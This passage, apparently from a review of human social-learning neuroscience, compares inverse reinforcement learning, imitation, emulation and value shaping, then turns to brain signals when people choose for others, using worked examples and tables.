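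Collette and colleagues had to estimate the multipliers from the data because they didn't know participants' starting beliefs or how reliably participants thought the agent followed its values. *Learning from other minds*, a critical review of RL models of social learning, argues more broadly that incremental rules of this kind underestimate people, who can draw flexible inferences from a single observation because they have a model of how mental states cause actions.

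### Copying, and copying in reverse

The main rival was an imitation model that never considers foods. Every machine starts with an imitation value of 0.5, which moves towards 1 each time the agent picks that machine, by the same kind of rule as in Burke and colleagues' model. One choice might raise it to 0.6. Plain copying would fail with the dissimilar agent, so Collette and colleagues added a parameter θ that lets participants reverse what they have learned when they choose for themselves:

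own value = (1 − θ) × imitation value + θ × (1 − imitation value)

At θ = 0 the participant copies the agent and the machine is still worth 0.6, while at θ = 1 the participant does the opposite and it is worth 0.4. A second version of the model also lowers the value of the machine the agent turned down, using a separate learning rate. In a third rival model, which Collette and colleagues call the probabilistic rank-order model, the participant infers how the agent ranks the three machines, again without considering what they pay.

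Inverse RL explained participants' choices better than all three alternative models, and it did better than the main imitation model for almost every participant. When the researchers generated artificial choices from each model, the model that had produced the choices usually fitted them best, so the models make different predictions.

They differ most over the middle machine. Take three machines that give out the participant's favourite, middle and least liked foods with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (the best machine), 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 (the middle one), and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 (the worst). Their values depend on how much the participant likes the middle food:

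| Liking for the three foods | Best machine | Middle machine | Worst machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 3, 2.8, 1 | 2.76 | 2.48 | 1.56 |
| 3, 1.2, 1 | 2.44 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

All three people should choose the best machine most often and the worst least often. But the second should choose the middle machine nearly as often as the best, and the third only slightly more often than the worst. The agents' preferences were evenly spaced, so they chose the middle machine at a rate roughly halfway between the other two. A participant who reversed the agent's choices would also choose it at roughly that rate. Participants differed widely in how often they chose the middle machine after watching the dissimilar agent, and inverse RL captured this variation much better than reversing the agent's choices did.

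In their reply to the reviewers, Collette and colleagues explain that the multipliers, although nominally about beliefs, can also absorb each participant's own relative liking for the three foods. The imitation models had nothing equivalent, which weakens the comparison. If the variation came from taste, the result still supports their conclusion, because participants could not act on a liking for a food without some idea of which machine supplied it. But flexible multipliers could also fit variation that had some other cause, such as confusion about how to use a dissimilar agent's choices.

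A cleaner test of whether people infer rewards would introduce new machines. People who have learned what each machine pays can compare an old machine with a new one they have watched the agent choose in a different setting. They couldn't make this comparison if they had learned only how often the agent chose each machine, because those frequencies depend on which other machines were available. Collette and colleagues make this argument for inverse RL, but their experiment used the same three machines throughout.

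Copying can also bring a learner's values closer to an expert's without any inference about what the expert wants or believes. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching a grid of 100 squares for rewards alongside an expert. Some learners simply added a bonus to the value of any action they saw the expert take. They reached the expert's level of performance during training, and their values came to resemble the expert's. But these learners also collected rewards of their own, and the rewards were worth the same to them as to the expert. Collette and colleagues' participants had neither advantage when they watched the dissimilar agent, so that half of the experiment provides most of the evidence for inference.

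### Value through the other person's eyes

The researchers used the scans to test whose tastes the brain used while participants watched. In the worked example, the chosen machine is worth 2.13 to the agent and 1.87 to a participant with opposite tastes. Collette and colleagues call the value to the agent, based on the agent's own preferences, agent-referential value. A region that tracks it should become more active as the machine's value to the agent rises, whichever agent is playing. A region that tracks the participant's own value should also become more active when the agent is similar to the participant, but less active when the agent is dissimilar.

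Activity in a cluster at the front of the dmPFC rose with the agent's value by about the same amount in both cases. No region tracked the participant's own value while the agent was choosing. When participants chose for themselves after watching the dissimilar agent, a site further forward on the midline tracked the chosen machine's value to them. So participants seem to have valued the machines from the agent's point of view while watching, and from their own when making their own choices.

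Agent-referential value also rises with the number of times the agent has chosen a machine, so a region that tracked only the machine's popularity might look similar. The researchers therefore compared the inverse RL and popularity models within a dmPFC region taken from a standard brain atlas. In the front part of that region, the probability that inverse RL explained activity better was above 95%. This makes popularity a less likely explanation, though both models use the same record of choices.

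A second set of signals appeared when the agent's choice came up on the screen. The researchers measured how far each choice changed the observer's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over the three foods,

new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

The KL divergence between the new and old beliefs is zero when beliefs don't change and grows as the new beliefs move away from the old ones. In the worked example it is 0.40 × ln(1.2) + 0.33 × ln(1) + 0.27 × ln(0.8), or about 0.013. Activity tracked this quantity in the TPJ and adjacent pSTS, the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) and the dorsal striatum. The pre-SMA is a midline region that helps to select actions, and the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, is involved in learning the value of actions. The signals were similar for both agents. No region tracked the imitation model's prediction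 error at the same threshold.

In the 2012 experiment, the TPJ also tracked the sAPE, which likewise measures what an observer learns from someone's choice. Earlier studies had found error signals in the striatum when people saw another person's rewards, but participants in this study had to infer them. Collette and colleagues caution that in their model a change in beliefs about prizes also changes the value of a machine, so the signals may partly reflect updated values.

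People with stronger agent-value signals in the dmPFC while watching the dissimilar agent also did better at the slot machines (r = 0.39, p < 0.01). The correlation for the belief-update signal in the TPJ and pSTS was 0.17, which was not significant. With 43 people, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

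The performance score is also open to question. It measured how closely a participant's choices among their own best, middle and worst machines matched the agent's choices among its own. Because the agent's tastes were evenly spaced, a participant who had worked out exactly what each machine gave, but who disliked the middle food almost as much as the worst, would have scored lower than one who had learned just as much but had evenly spaced tastes. Collette and colleagues found that the score depended strongly on how often people chose the middle machine over the worst, a choice that such differences in taste would affect.

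### What participants knew beforehand

The experiment shows that people can infer hidden payoffs from someone's choices when they already know that person's tastes. It does not show that they can infer the tastes in the same setting, because participants had learned them before the slot machines appeared. Collette and colleagues define the task as inferring rewards from behaviour together with knowledge of the agent's preferences, and conclude that the brain performs "a variation of" inverse RL. In standard inverse RL, the reward function is unknown, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of inferring it ill-posed because of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found.

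Prior knowledge of the agent's likings was important because, without it, different combinations of likings and food probabilities can explain the same choices. In the example, an agent with likings of 3, 2 and 1 values a machine with food probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at 2.13. An agent with likings of 1, 2 and 3 gives the same value to a machine with probabilities of 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. If every machine's probabilities were reversed in this way, the two agents would make the same choices equally often, and an observer who knew neither the likings nor the probabilities could not tell them apart.

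Participants did infer preferences in the earlier phase, when they watched the agent choose between foods. They could see the foods, so nothing about the options was hidden. The researchers also scanned participants during that phase, but left the results for a later paper.

### Inferring the preferences instead

In other studies, participants have had to learn someone's preferences, usually while seeing the options in full. Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences*, scanned people's brains as they learned about another agent's attitude to risk. In the art experiment by Farmer and colleagues, participants could see both paintings and had to learn only whose taste resembled their own.

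*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people infer what others prefer from their choices and decision times. Sixteen "dictators" repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. Another 46 people then watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated what division that dictator liked best. These observers always saw both options and, depending on the condition, also saw the dictator's choice, the time it took to decide, both or neither.

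A choice alone shows which option someone prefers, but reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. Decision times help because people take longer to choose between options they like about equally. If someone's ideal is to keep 60% of the points, choosing between keeping 50% and 70% is hard because both are equally far from the ideal, while choosing between 60% and 90% is easy.

After 12 decisions, the rank correlation between observers' estimates and the dictators' actual preferences was 0.84 when observers saw the choices and 0.41 when they saw only the decision times. When they saw neither, it was 0.13 and not significant, and they mostly relied on their own preference. Adding decision times to choices left the correlation at 0.84, which surprised the researchers. Observers performed close to an ideal Bayesian learner when they could see choices, but well below it when they could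 see only decision times.

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* comes closer to the standard inverse RL problem, because its participants had to infer an agent's preferences from its movements. They steered a robot around a grid with trees and patches of red ground while avoiding a monster that would eat the robot. In the first experiment, they predicted the monster's moves and rated how much it liked each feature. They could see the landscape, but no screen showed how much the monster valued a tree. In other conditions, the researchers told participants the monster's preferences in advance.

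None of these experiments asked people to infer a person's tastes and the payoffs of the options at the same time. Researchers have so far studied that problem more in simulations. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that learns about both a task and the person performing it, and can infer choices or rewards it has not observed. Computational work has been slower to deal with people who are still learning, as the agents in the slot-machine experiment were. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most methods for inferring rewards from imperfect human behaviour assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. An observer who made that assumption about the slot-machine agents would give their early guesses as much weight as their later, better-informed choices.

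## When do people copy others, and when do they infer their goals?

A traveller changing trains at an unfamiliar station sees a man with a suitcase take the left-hand stairs, and follows him. Copying him takes almost no effort, and it works if they are going to the same place. If she instead guesses from the suitcase that he wants the airport train, she can take the lift if the stairs are closed, or go the other way if she isn't flying. Inferring his goal takes more work because she has to consider where he might be going, know which platform each route leads to, and plan her own way there.

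Copying the man is imitation, and working from his goal is emulation, but not every field uses the words this way. In animal research, according to *Social learning in humans and other animals*, an emulator learns only what goal another animal reached and finds its own way there, usually by trial and error. An imitator reproduces both the goal and the steps, so imitation is more demanding. Morishita and Suzuki use "emulation" for learning from other people's rewards and call goal inference "higher-order emulation". Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) use the words as in the station example in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, and study how the brain chooses between the two.

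### A choice on which the two disagree

Participants played for green, red and blue tokens. At any moment one colour was worth ten cents and the other two were worth nothing, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Three slot machines gave out the tokens, and the colours on the front of each machine showed its odds of giving each colour. On each trial, one machine was unavailable.

On two-thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of another player, who they knew had full information about the valuable colour and always chose correctly. They saw which token this player received but not what it was worth, so they couldn't learn from the player's winnings. On the remaining trials, participants played for themselves.

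In the slot-machine study with hidden food prizes, participants knew the agent's tastes and had to infer what the machines held. In the token study, they could see the machines' odds but not the goal. However, the valuable token was worth the same to both players, so participants didn't have to infer a taste that differed from their own. The "goal" was a fact about the tokens that only one player knew.

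Suppose that green is valuable and the machines have these odds:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On one trial C is unavailable and the other player picks A over B. This makes sense only if green is valuable, because B would have been the better machine for red or blue. On the next two trials A is unavailable, and the player picks C over B, since C gives green 20% of the time and B only 5%. The participant then chooses between A and C. Someone who copies the player's last choice takes C, while someone who has worked out that green is valuable takes A.

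### Weighting each strategy by its reliability

The emulation model starts by giving each colour a one-in-three chance of being valuable. After each choice by the other player, it rules out the colours for which that choice would have been wrong and rescales the rest. Before the next choice, it moves 1% of the belief in each colour to the other two, so that it can recover when the valuable colour changes. After the three trials above it gives green a 99% chance and blue 1%. A machine's value is its odds weighted by these beliefs:

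value of A = (0.99 × 0.75) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.74

value of C = (0.99 × 0.20) + (0.01 × 0.75) = 0.21

With β = 5, the softmax gives a 94% chance of choosing A.

In the researchers' original imitation model, a machine's value moves towards 1 when the other player picks it and towards −1 when the player rejects it. At a learning rate of 0.3, A now has a value of 0.30 and C has 0.51, so imitation favours C. The researchers later replaced this model with a simpler rule that copies the player's most recent choice among the machines on offer. With β = 1, that rule gives A a 27% chance of being chosen.

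A weight ω then combines the two:

chance of choosing A = ω × (chance under emulation) + (1 − ω) × (chance under imitation)

The weight depends on reliability. Emulation is reliable when its values clearly separate the machines, which Charpentier and colleagues measure with entropy, a quantity that is lowest when one machine stands out and highest when all three look equally good. They rescale it using each person's practice trials, so that reliability runs from about 0 to about 1. In the original model, imitation had a reliability too, which fell when the other player did something unexpected, and ω depended on the difference between the two. The later version uses emulation's reliability alone:

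ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−(emulation reliability + δ)))

Here δ is a person's standing bias towards emulation or, if negative, towards imitation.

If the practice trials covered the full range of entropy, emulation's reliability in the example is 0.97. For someone with δ = −0.5, ω is then 0.616, and the chance of choosing A is (0.616 × 0.94) + (0.384 × 0.27), or about 68%. In half of the blocks, the researchers changed the odds on every machine from 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With these odds, the participant is still 99% sure that green is valuable, but the machines are harder to tell apart, so reliability drops to 0.16, ω drops to 0.42, and the chance of choosing A falls to about 46%. Emulation can therefore be "unreliable" even when the observer knows the goal, because knowing it gives little help in choosing a machine.

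Under this rule, behaviour also changes gradually with reliability. Raising reliability from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of emulating by e, or about 2.7, so someone who emulates 40% of the time when reliability is 0 does so 64% of the time when it is 1.

### Two samples

Charpentier and colleagues scanned 30 people, then registered their models and analysis plan publicly before collecting data from a second sample. For that they recruited 33 people and kept 30. To compare the models, they fitted each one to 24 participants and checked how many choices by the other six it predicted:

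| Model | First sample | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Mix weighted by reliability, as registered | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Mix in which imitation copies the last choice | 76.5% | 76.2% |

The top two rows show the better of the two versions the researchers tried. In both samples, a mix of the two strategies explained people's choices better than either one alone.

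It is harder to establish whether people adjust their mix of copying and emulation from trial to trial. The researchers varied the machines' odds and whether the valuable colour changed once or five times in a 30-trial block. In the first sample, the fitted weight on emulation averaged 0.60 when the odds were clear and the colour changed often, and 0.47 when the odds were unclear and the colour was stable. In the second sample, the averages were 0.55 and 0.43. The model that produced these weights assumes that they vary with reliability, so the weights can't be used to confirm that assumption.

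In a separate comparison, the emulation-only model fitted better when the odds were clear, and the imitation-only model fitted better when the odds were unclear and the colour was stable. People who always mixed the two strategies in the same proportion could produce much the same pattern, because unclear odds move the emulation model's predictions towards 50% whatever weight people give it. None of the nine registered models had a fixed mix, so the experiment did not test this alternative directly.

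### What replicated in the brain

In the registered analysis, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC) followed emulation reliability in both samples (t = 3.50, then 2.62). The left TPJ also passed the researchers' test in both, but with t values of 1.72 and 1.96, it passed only because the test was one-tailed. A one-tailed test is defensible in the second sample, where they had predicted the direction in advance. The right TPJ passed only in the first sample. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), also lists the rostral cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain's midline. The preprint's evidence for a cingulate signal of emulation reliability comes from an exploratory search across both samples.

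Signals for updating beliefs about the valuable token replicated in the dmPFC, the pre-SMA and the dorsal striatum, but the signals for imitation did not. In the first sample, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, had followed imitation's reliability, but nothing comparable appeared in the second. Charpentier and colleagues therefore tried the simpler rule of copying the last choice. They found a signal in the pre-SMA in both samples when the other player departed from their previous choice. They describe this part of the work as exploratory, and it still needs to be tested in a sample that was not used to develop the model.

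The researchers chose their vlPFC region based on an earlier study, which had found that activity there tracked the reliability of two ways of learning from one's *own* rewards. They suggest that the vlPFC may help to choose between strategies in general. They acknowledge that emulation is least reliable in their task when it is hardest, so the signal may partly reflect difficulty.

### Learning from oneself and from others

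The same group later studied how people weigh what they see others do against their own results. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 126 people online and then another 493. On each trial, participants watched another player choose between two boxes, hoping to get a particular token, orange or blue. They then chose a token themselves and saw how many points it gave them. Participants knew that the other player knew which token was more valuable but was still learning which box supplied it.

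When participants' own results and their observations of the other player pointed to different tokens, they followed the observations about half the time (52% in the smaller sample and 49% in the larger). They relied less on their own results, and more on the other player, when their own results had recently been inconsistent. They relied less on observation when the boxes had been giving inconsistent tokens.

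This time the researchers did compare a fixed mix with one that shifts with reliability, and the two came out almost level. The shifting mix predicted held-out choices with an accuracy of 0.595 against 0.593 in the smaller sample, and 0.608 against 0.607 in the larger. A criterion that penalises complexity slightly favoured the fixed mix. The researchers concluded that no single model described everybody, and sorted participants by the model that best fitted each of them:

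| Best-fitting model | 126 people | 493 people |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 17% | 5% |
| Observation only | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed mix | 11% | 32% |
| Mix that shifts with reliability | 21% | 27% |
| No learning, such as always favouring one side | 20% | 17% |

The groups' behavior differed in ways that fit their labels. For instance, the people with a shifting mix recovered fastest when the valuable token changed. But the share with a fixed mix nearly tripled from one sample to the other, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common each style is in the population. Still, they show that a model that fits best on average may describe only a minority of the people in an experiment. The 2019 work, with 30 people per sample, could not have sorted its participants this way.

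The groups in the 2024 study also differed in anxiety and autism-related traits. Morishita and Suzuki cite another study that linked autism-like traits in the general population to how much people rely on inferring goals. *Novel automated method to assess group dynamics reveals deficits in behavioral contagion*, a paper on rats, describes this link in adults as reduced goal emulation.

Outside the laboratory, people can also choose whom to watch. In a recent experiment by Morishita and Suzuki, participants generally preferred to learn from partners who explored little. Those with the strongest preference for such partners mostly copied actions, while those who preferred partners who explored more learned more from their partners' rewards. This makes sense, because a partner who explores little is more consistent and so easier to copy, while one who explores more reveals more about unfamiliar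 options.

### Another person's choice as a reward

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, asked what copying does to the person who copies. They compared three possibilities. In decision biasing, seeing someone choose an option makes the observer more likely to pick it next time and leaves no lasting trace. In model-based imitation, the observer keeps a separate record of the other person's preferences and consults it when choosing. In value shaping, the observed choice raises the value that the observer personally gives to the option, as a small win would:

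new value = old value + imitation rate × (1 − old value)

If a symbol is worth 0.2 to the observer and the imitation rate is 0.1, seeing someone choose it raises its value to 0.28. The value then stays at 0.28 until the observer's own results or more observed choices change it.

Participants chose between two symbols that could win or lose them a point. Between their own choices, they saw the choices of a supposed fellow participant, but never that person's results. A computer actually generated these choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time when playing a skilled demonstrator and 20% of the time when playing an unskilled one. Participants knew that each symbol had the same value for both players.

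Earlier experiments had alternated one observation with one choice. Najar and colleagues allowed several observations or several choices in a row, so they could test whether the influence of demonstrations added up and whether it lasted beyond the next choice. They found both effects. The usual form of decision biasing reproduced neither, and a version with a short-term memory for demonstrations reproduced only the first.

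Value shaping fitted best for participants who watched skilled demonstrators in both experiments, with 24 and 44 people, and again in a reanalysis of an existing dataset of 302. With unskilled demonstrators, a model with no social learning fitted best. The evidence is strong against decision biasing but weaker against model-based imitation. Model-based imitation also predicted a lasting influence, so the main evidence against it is that value shaping fitted the data better overall, and only somewhat better.

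Participants' own results affected how they valued the options more than the demonstrator's choices did, even when the demonstrator was doing better. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own information, or may discount a choice whose result they never see. To explain how participants learned whom to ignore, they proposed that the imitation rate rises when the demonstrator picks the option the learner already thinks is better, and falls otherwise. This doesn't require the learner to infer what the other person is thinking, but a learner who starts out wrong would come to trust someone who shares the mistake.

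### A third strategy, or a kind of imitation?

Value shaping doesn't represent what the demonstrator wants, so it is a form of imitation. It uses the same update as the imitation model that Charpentier and colleagues registered, moving the chosen option's value towards 1. But their model keeps a separate tally for copying, and the weight ω can reduce that tally's influence when copying stops being useful. Value shaping instead combines the demonstrator's choices and the learner's own results in a single value. A learner who later discovers that the demonstrator was incompetent can discard a separate tally but can't easily remove the demonstrator's influence from a combined value.

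The claim that the observer's *values* change goes somewhat beyond the data. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that an extra reward, a higher value and a stronger tendency to pick an option are equivalent in a task made of single choices, and that separating them would take tasks with several steps. A symbol's value here is also only its chance of winning a point, so a higher value is a revised belief about payoffs and not necessarily a lasting change in taste.

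Two differences between the studies may explain why one team found lasting effects of demonstrations while the other found that a rule copying only the last choice fit best. The valuable token in the 2019 experiment changed up to five times in a block, so older choices soon went out of date. The emulation part of the model also used earlier choices, which left less for imitation to explain.

Najar and colleagues suggest that people infer goals when demonstrations are their only source of information, and copy when they also have results of their own. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Its participants saw their own results, yet many still learned from the other player. They couldn't simply copy, because the player chose boxes and they chose tokens, so they at least had to connect each box with the token it usually gave. But value shaping could also explain this, by raising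 the value of the token instead of the box.

A demonstrator who wants something different from the observer would be a better test, because value shaping would then make the observer's choices worse. The food-machine experiment included such a demonstrator, and participants did well enough after watching it that value shaping cannot have been their main strategy. But they also made extra choices of the worst machine, as we would expect if they had inferred the demonstrator's goals and also copied it a little.

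## What does the brain compute when someone chooses for another person?

In the experiments on prediction and imitation, people used what they knew about others to earn rewards for themselves. Someone choosing for another person has to deal with two sets of values, their own and the other person's, which may favour different options. For example, a jazz lover buying a record for a friend who prefers opera has to act on the friend's tastes and not her own. Nicolle and colleagues looked for both sets of values in the brain at once, using choices between money sooner and money later.

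### Discounting

Most people would rather have £100 today than £100 in a year, because the value they give to a reward falls as the wait for it grows. Economists call this discounting. The usual formula for it is hyperbolic:

value today = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The discount rate k is higher for impatient people. Suppose someone can have £25 now or £80 in 100 days. If their k is 0.01 per day, the £80 is worth 80 / (1 + 0.01 × 100) = £40 to them today, so they wait. If their k is 0.03, it is worth 80 / (1 + 0.03 × 100) = £20, so they take the £25. Researchers estimate k from a person's answers to many such questions, usually with a softmax to allow for inconsistent answers.

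If a brain region represents someone's preference, its activity should follow the difference between the value of the option they prefer and the value of the other one. To show how they could tell two people's signals apart, Nicolle and colleagues give an illustration in which the subject's value difference is 15 on two trials, while the partner's is 5 on one and 10 on the other. These invented offers produce those numbers if k is 0.01 for the subject and 0.03 for the partner:

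| Offer | Values to the subject | Subject's difference | Values to the partner | Partner's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 now or £80 in 100 days | 25 and 40 | 15 | 25 and 20 | 5 |
| £35 now or £100 in 100 days | 35 and 50 | 15 | 35 and 25 | 10 |

Activity that tracks the subject's preference should be the same on both trials, and activity that tracks the partner's preference should be stronger on the second.

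### Patient and impatient partners

The researchers gave 87 people an online questionnaire of 100 such choices. They picked the ten people with the highest discount rates and the ten with the lowest, and paired each impatient person with a patient one. Partners learned each other's habits by guessing the other's questionnaire answers through trial and error. Then they met, and each went into the scanner while the other watched from the operator's room.

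In the scanner, subjects saw new offers in blocks of 40, choosing for themselves in some blocks and for their partner in others. At the end, the researchers paid the subject for one randomly selected choice made for themselves, and the partner for one made on the partner's behalf. They had simulated 10,000 sets of offers to find one that kept the two people's value differences as unrelated as possible, and the average correlation in the data was only −0.11. They excluded one subject whose choices still differed from the partner's by 30% at the end of the learning session, which left 19 subjects.

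The usual division between the vmPFC for one's own values and the front of the dmPFC for other minds came from studies in which people mostly made their own choices and only thought about other people's. The brain might therefore separate self from other, or it might separate the choice a person makes (the executed choice) from one the person only represents (the modelled choice). Choosing for a partner distinguishes these possibilities, because the executed choice then follows the partner's values and the chooser's own preference is the modelled one.

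### The swap

When subjects chose for themselves, vmPFC activity rose with the difference between the values they gave to the chosen and unchosen options. Activity in the front part of the dmPFC rose with the partner's value difference, although the partner's preferences had no bearing on the choice. When subjects chose for the partner, vmPFC activity followed the partner's values and dmPFC activity followed the subject's own.

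Nicolle and colleagues tested this pattern at five points running from the bottom to the top of the medial prefrontal cortex. For each subject, they measured how much more each point responded to executed values than to modelled ones, and fitted a line through the five results. The slope was consistent across subjects (t = 6.28, p < 0.00001), with executed values towards the bottom and modelled values towards the top. The same analysis for self versus other showed no reliable slope (t = −1.06, p > 0.30), and the two slopes differed significantly (t = 6.18). The cortex around the TPJ showed a similar gradient for executed and modelled choices (t = 4.25) but none for self and other.

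The researchers also tested the swap directly. They found the sites with the strongest effects using only choices made for oneself, measured those sites during choices for the partner, and then did the reverse. This guards against choosing a site because noise happened to favour it. The swap held in the medial prefrontal cortex and around the TPJ. The separate maps for each condition were weaker evidence, because the researchers did not correct them for the number of places searched and included them only as illustrations.

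Subjects might have enjoyed pleasing their partners, which could also produce a vmPFC signal. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes such vicarious valuation, such as enjoying cooking a friend's favourite food, and notes that it activates the vmPFC. That pleasure would plausibly grow with the partner's value difference. But it would not explain why the subject's own preferences stopped affecting the vmPFC and affected the dmPFC instead.

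The dmPFC signal is harder to interpret. Nicolle and colleagues think subjects most likely simulated the choice they would have made for themselves, but they also consider that subjects may have been estimating how far their own values would sway the partner. If so, people with a stronger signal might choose options for the partner that were closer to their own tastes, but a signal that only recorded their own preference separately need not affect the choice.

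Nicolle and colleagues suggest that planning requires the ability to compute preferences that have no use in the current choice, because the best move now can depend on what a person will want later. The setting may also have encouraged subjects to compute these preferences, since they had just learned their partner's habits, alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner, and knew that the partner was watching. The experiment does not show that people routinely work out what someone else would want while choosing for themselves.

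### Choosing for someone whose tastes are unfamiliar

In *Empathic choice involves vmPFC value signals that are modulated by social processing*, Janowski, Camerer and Rangel (2012) scanned people while they bought DVDs for themselves with their own money, or for another person with that person's money. The same parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) computed the value of the DVDs in both cases.

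When subjects bought films for other people, they valued each film by mixing two estimates. Self-simulation estimates what the film would be worth to the buyer, and other-simulation estimates what it would be worth to the other person. Suppose a buyer would pay $4 for a film, thinks the other person would pay $10, and gives her own taste a weight of 0.3. When buying for him, she values the film at (0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 10) = $8.20. Starting from her own $4 and adding 70% of the $6 gap gives the same figure.

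That second route may also explain why Janowski and colleagues found that activity in the inferior parietal lobule (IPL), an area next to the TPJ, tracked the distance between the two people's preferences and modulated the value signals in the vmPFC. They regard this as a hint about how the brain might form the mixture. Someone who starts from her own taste needs to know that distance to adjust her estimate. If she adjusts too little, her estimate stays too close to her own taste, an error that *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* calls egocentric bias.

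In the 2012 experiment with patient and impatient partners, the vmPFC followed the partner's values during choices for the partner, with no significant effect of the subject's own. The most likely reason for the difference from the DVD experiment is that these subjects had learned their partner's answers through practice, whereas the DVD buyers knew little about the person they were buying for. *Social Observation Increases Functional Segregation between MPFC Subregions Predicting Prosocial Consumer Decisions* draws a stronger conclusion from the same two experiments, that the vmPFC values choices for others only when the chooser knows their tastes well or simulates them. Both experiments are consistent with this, but neither tested choosers who could do neither of these things, so they can't show that one or the other is necessary.

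### How closely the choices follow the other person's tastes

With practice, people's choices for someone else follow that person's tastes fairly closely. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) adapted the 2012 design. In one task, 20 people learned the answers of a real participant whose discount rate was very different from theirs. The researchers chose questions so that the two would disagree on at least half of them, so anyone who answered from their own taste would have been right about half the time at most. Participants averaged 89% correct over 80 questions, but this excludes anyone who scored below 80%.

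The choices in the scanner agree with this. A model with separate discount rates for choices made for oneself and for the partner fitted better than a model with a single rate. The reported test statistics imply that all ten impatient participants chose more patiently for the partner than for themselves, and that all ten patient ones chose less patiently. Participants were about as consistent when choosing for the partner as for themselves, since a single β for both kinds of choice fitted best. Every participant therefore shifted toward the partner's preferences, though some may not have matched them fully.

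In a second task, 21 people chose between smaller, likelier amounts of money and larger, less likely ones. They were right about the other person's answers 88% of the time. But the other person was fictional, and the researchers had given that person the participant's own attitude to risk, so this accuracy is little evidence that the participants could learn someone else's tastes.

When people choose for others, they may also apply standards that belong to neither person. According to *Effects of individual and dyadic decision-making and normative reference on delay discounting*, people choose the larger, later reward more often for somebody else than for themselves, though less so when the recipient is socially distant. One study behind this claim, *What is for me is not for you*, by Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2010), linked offers of immediate money to greater activity in dopamine-related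 regions only when people were choosing for themselves. Immediate money may be less tempting when someone else will receive it.

Smith and Krajbich tracked the eye movements of people who were estimating a stranger's film ratings and learning from feedback. Some participants seemed to work from the stranger's ratings of the most similar films. Others relied on what people in general think of a film, which often gives a decent estimate without any knowledge of the individual.

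People who accurately predict what someone else would want may still choose differently for them. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reviews research on surrogates, who make medical decisions for someone else. Surrogates often lean towards their own preferences when deciding, but they also avoid a risk of death for another person more than they would for themselves, even when they predict that the other person feels as they do. Researchers have attributed this caution in doctors to professional accountability, but it is unclear why members of the public show it too.

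Delegated choice tests whether people can learn preferences that differ from their own, but not whether they know the reasons for those preferences. A partner who takes £25 now over £80 in 100 days may be impatient, may have rent due, or may doubt that the £80 will arrive. The researchers counted subjects as correct if they reproduced the partner's choices, which they could do without knowing the reason. If the partner regrets his habitual impatience, a subject who has learned it perfectly will make the same mistake for him.

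### Two places called dmPFC

The brain scans by Piva and colleagues seem at first to contradict the swap. In both of their tasks, vmPFC activity rose and dmPFC activity fell as the difference in value between the chosen and unchosen options grew, whoever the choice was for. In their main analysis, the values of the person whose preferences were irrelevant had no detectable effect in either region.

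Much of the disagreement comes from the name "dmPFC", which covers a large area. Piva and colleagues' sites were near the pre-SMA, 14 and 22 mm forward of the zero point on the standard brain atlas, while the dmPFC sites in Nicolle and colleagues' 2012 experiment were 38 to 50 mm forward. Nicolle and colleagues' rear site was also near the pre-SMA, and the signal there also had the opposite sign to the vmPFC's, so the two experiments agree on this point.

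The two teams disagree about the modelled values. When Piva and colleagues copied the 2012 analysis, they found a dmPFC signal for the values of the person whose preferences were irrelevant. Its peaks were only 16 and 12 mm forward, compared with 41 and 50 mm for the equivalent signals in 2012. They suggest this could count as a replication, but a signal in a different part of the dmPFC is weak support for the claim that the front part holds modelled values.

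The choice of analysis mattered because the two teams measured value differences in different ways. In 2012 the researchers gave the chosen value C and the unchosen value U separate weights, a and b, and tested whether a was larger than b. Their model can be rewritten as

a × C + b × U = (a − b)/2 × (C − U) + (a + b)/2 × (C + U)

so it also allowed for the total value on offer, C + U. Piva and colleagues' main analysis used only C − U. The two methods can give different answers if offers with a larger total also tend to have a larger gap between the options.

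Piva and colleagues argue that the rear dmPFC represents value in the same way for oneself and for others. They trained an algorithm called a classifier to tell trials with large value differences from trials with small ones, using the pattern of activity across a region. A classifier trained on choices for oneself also worked on choices for the other person, and vice versa. In the ten people who did both tasks, classifiers trained on choices about delay generally worked on choices about risk. The same method failed in the vmPFC.

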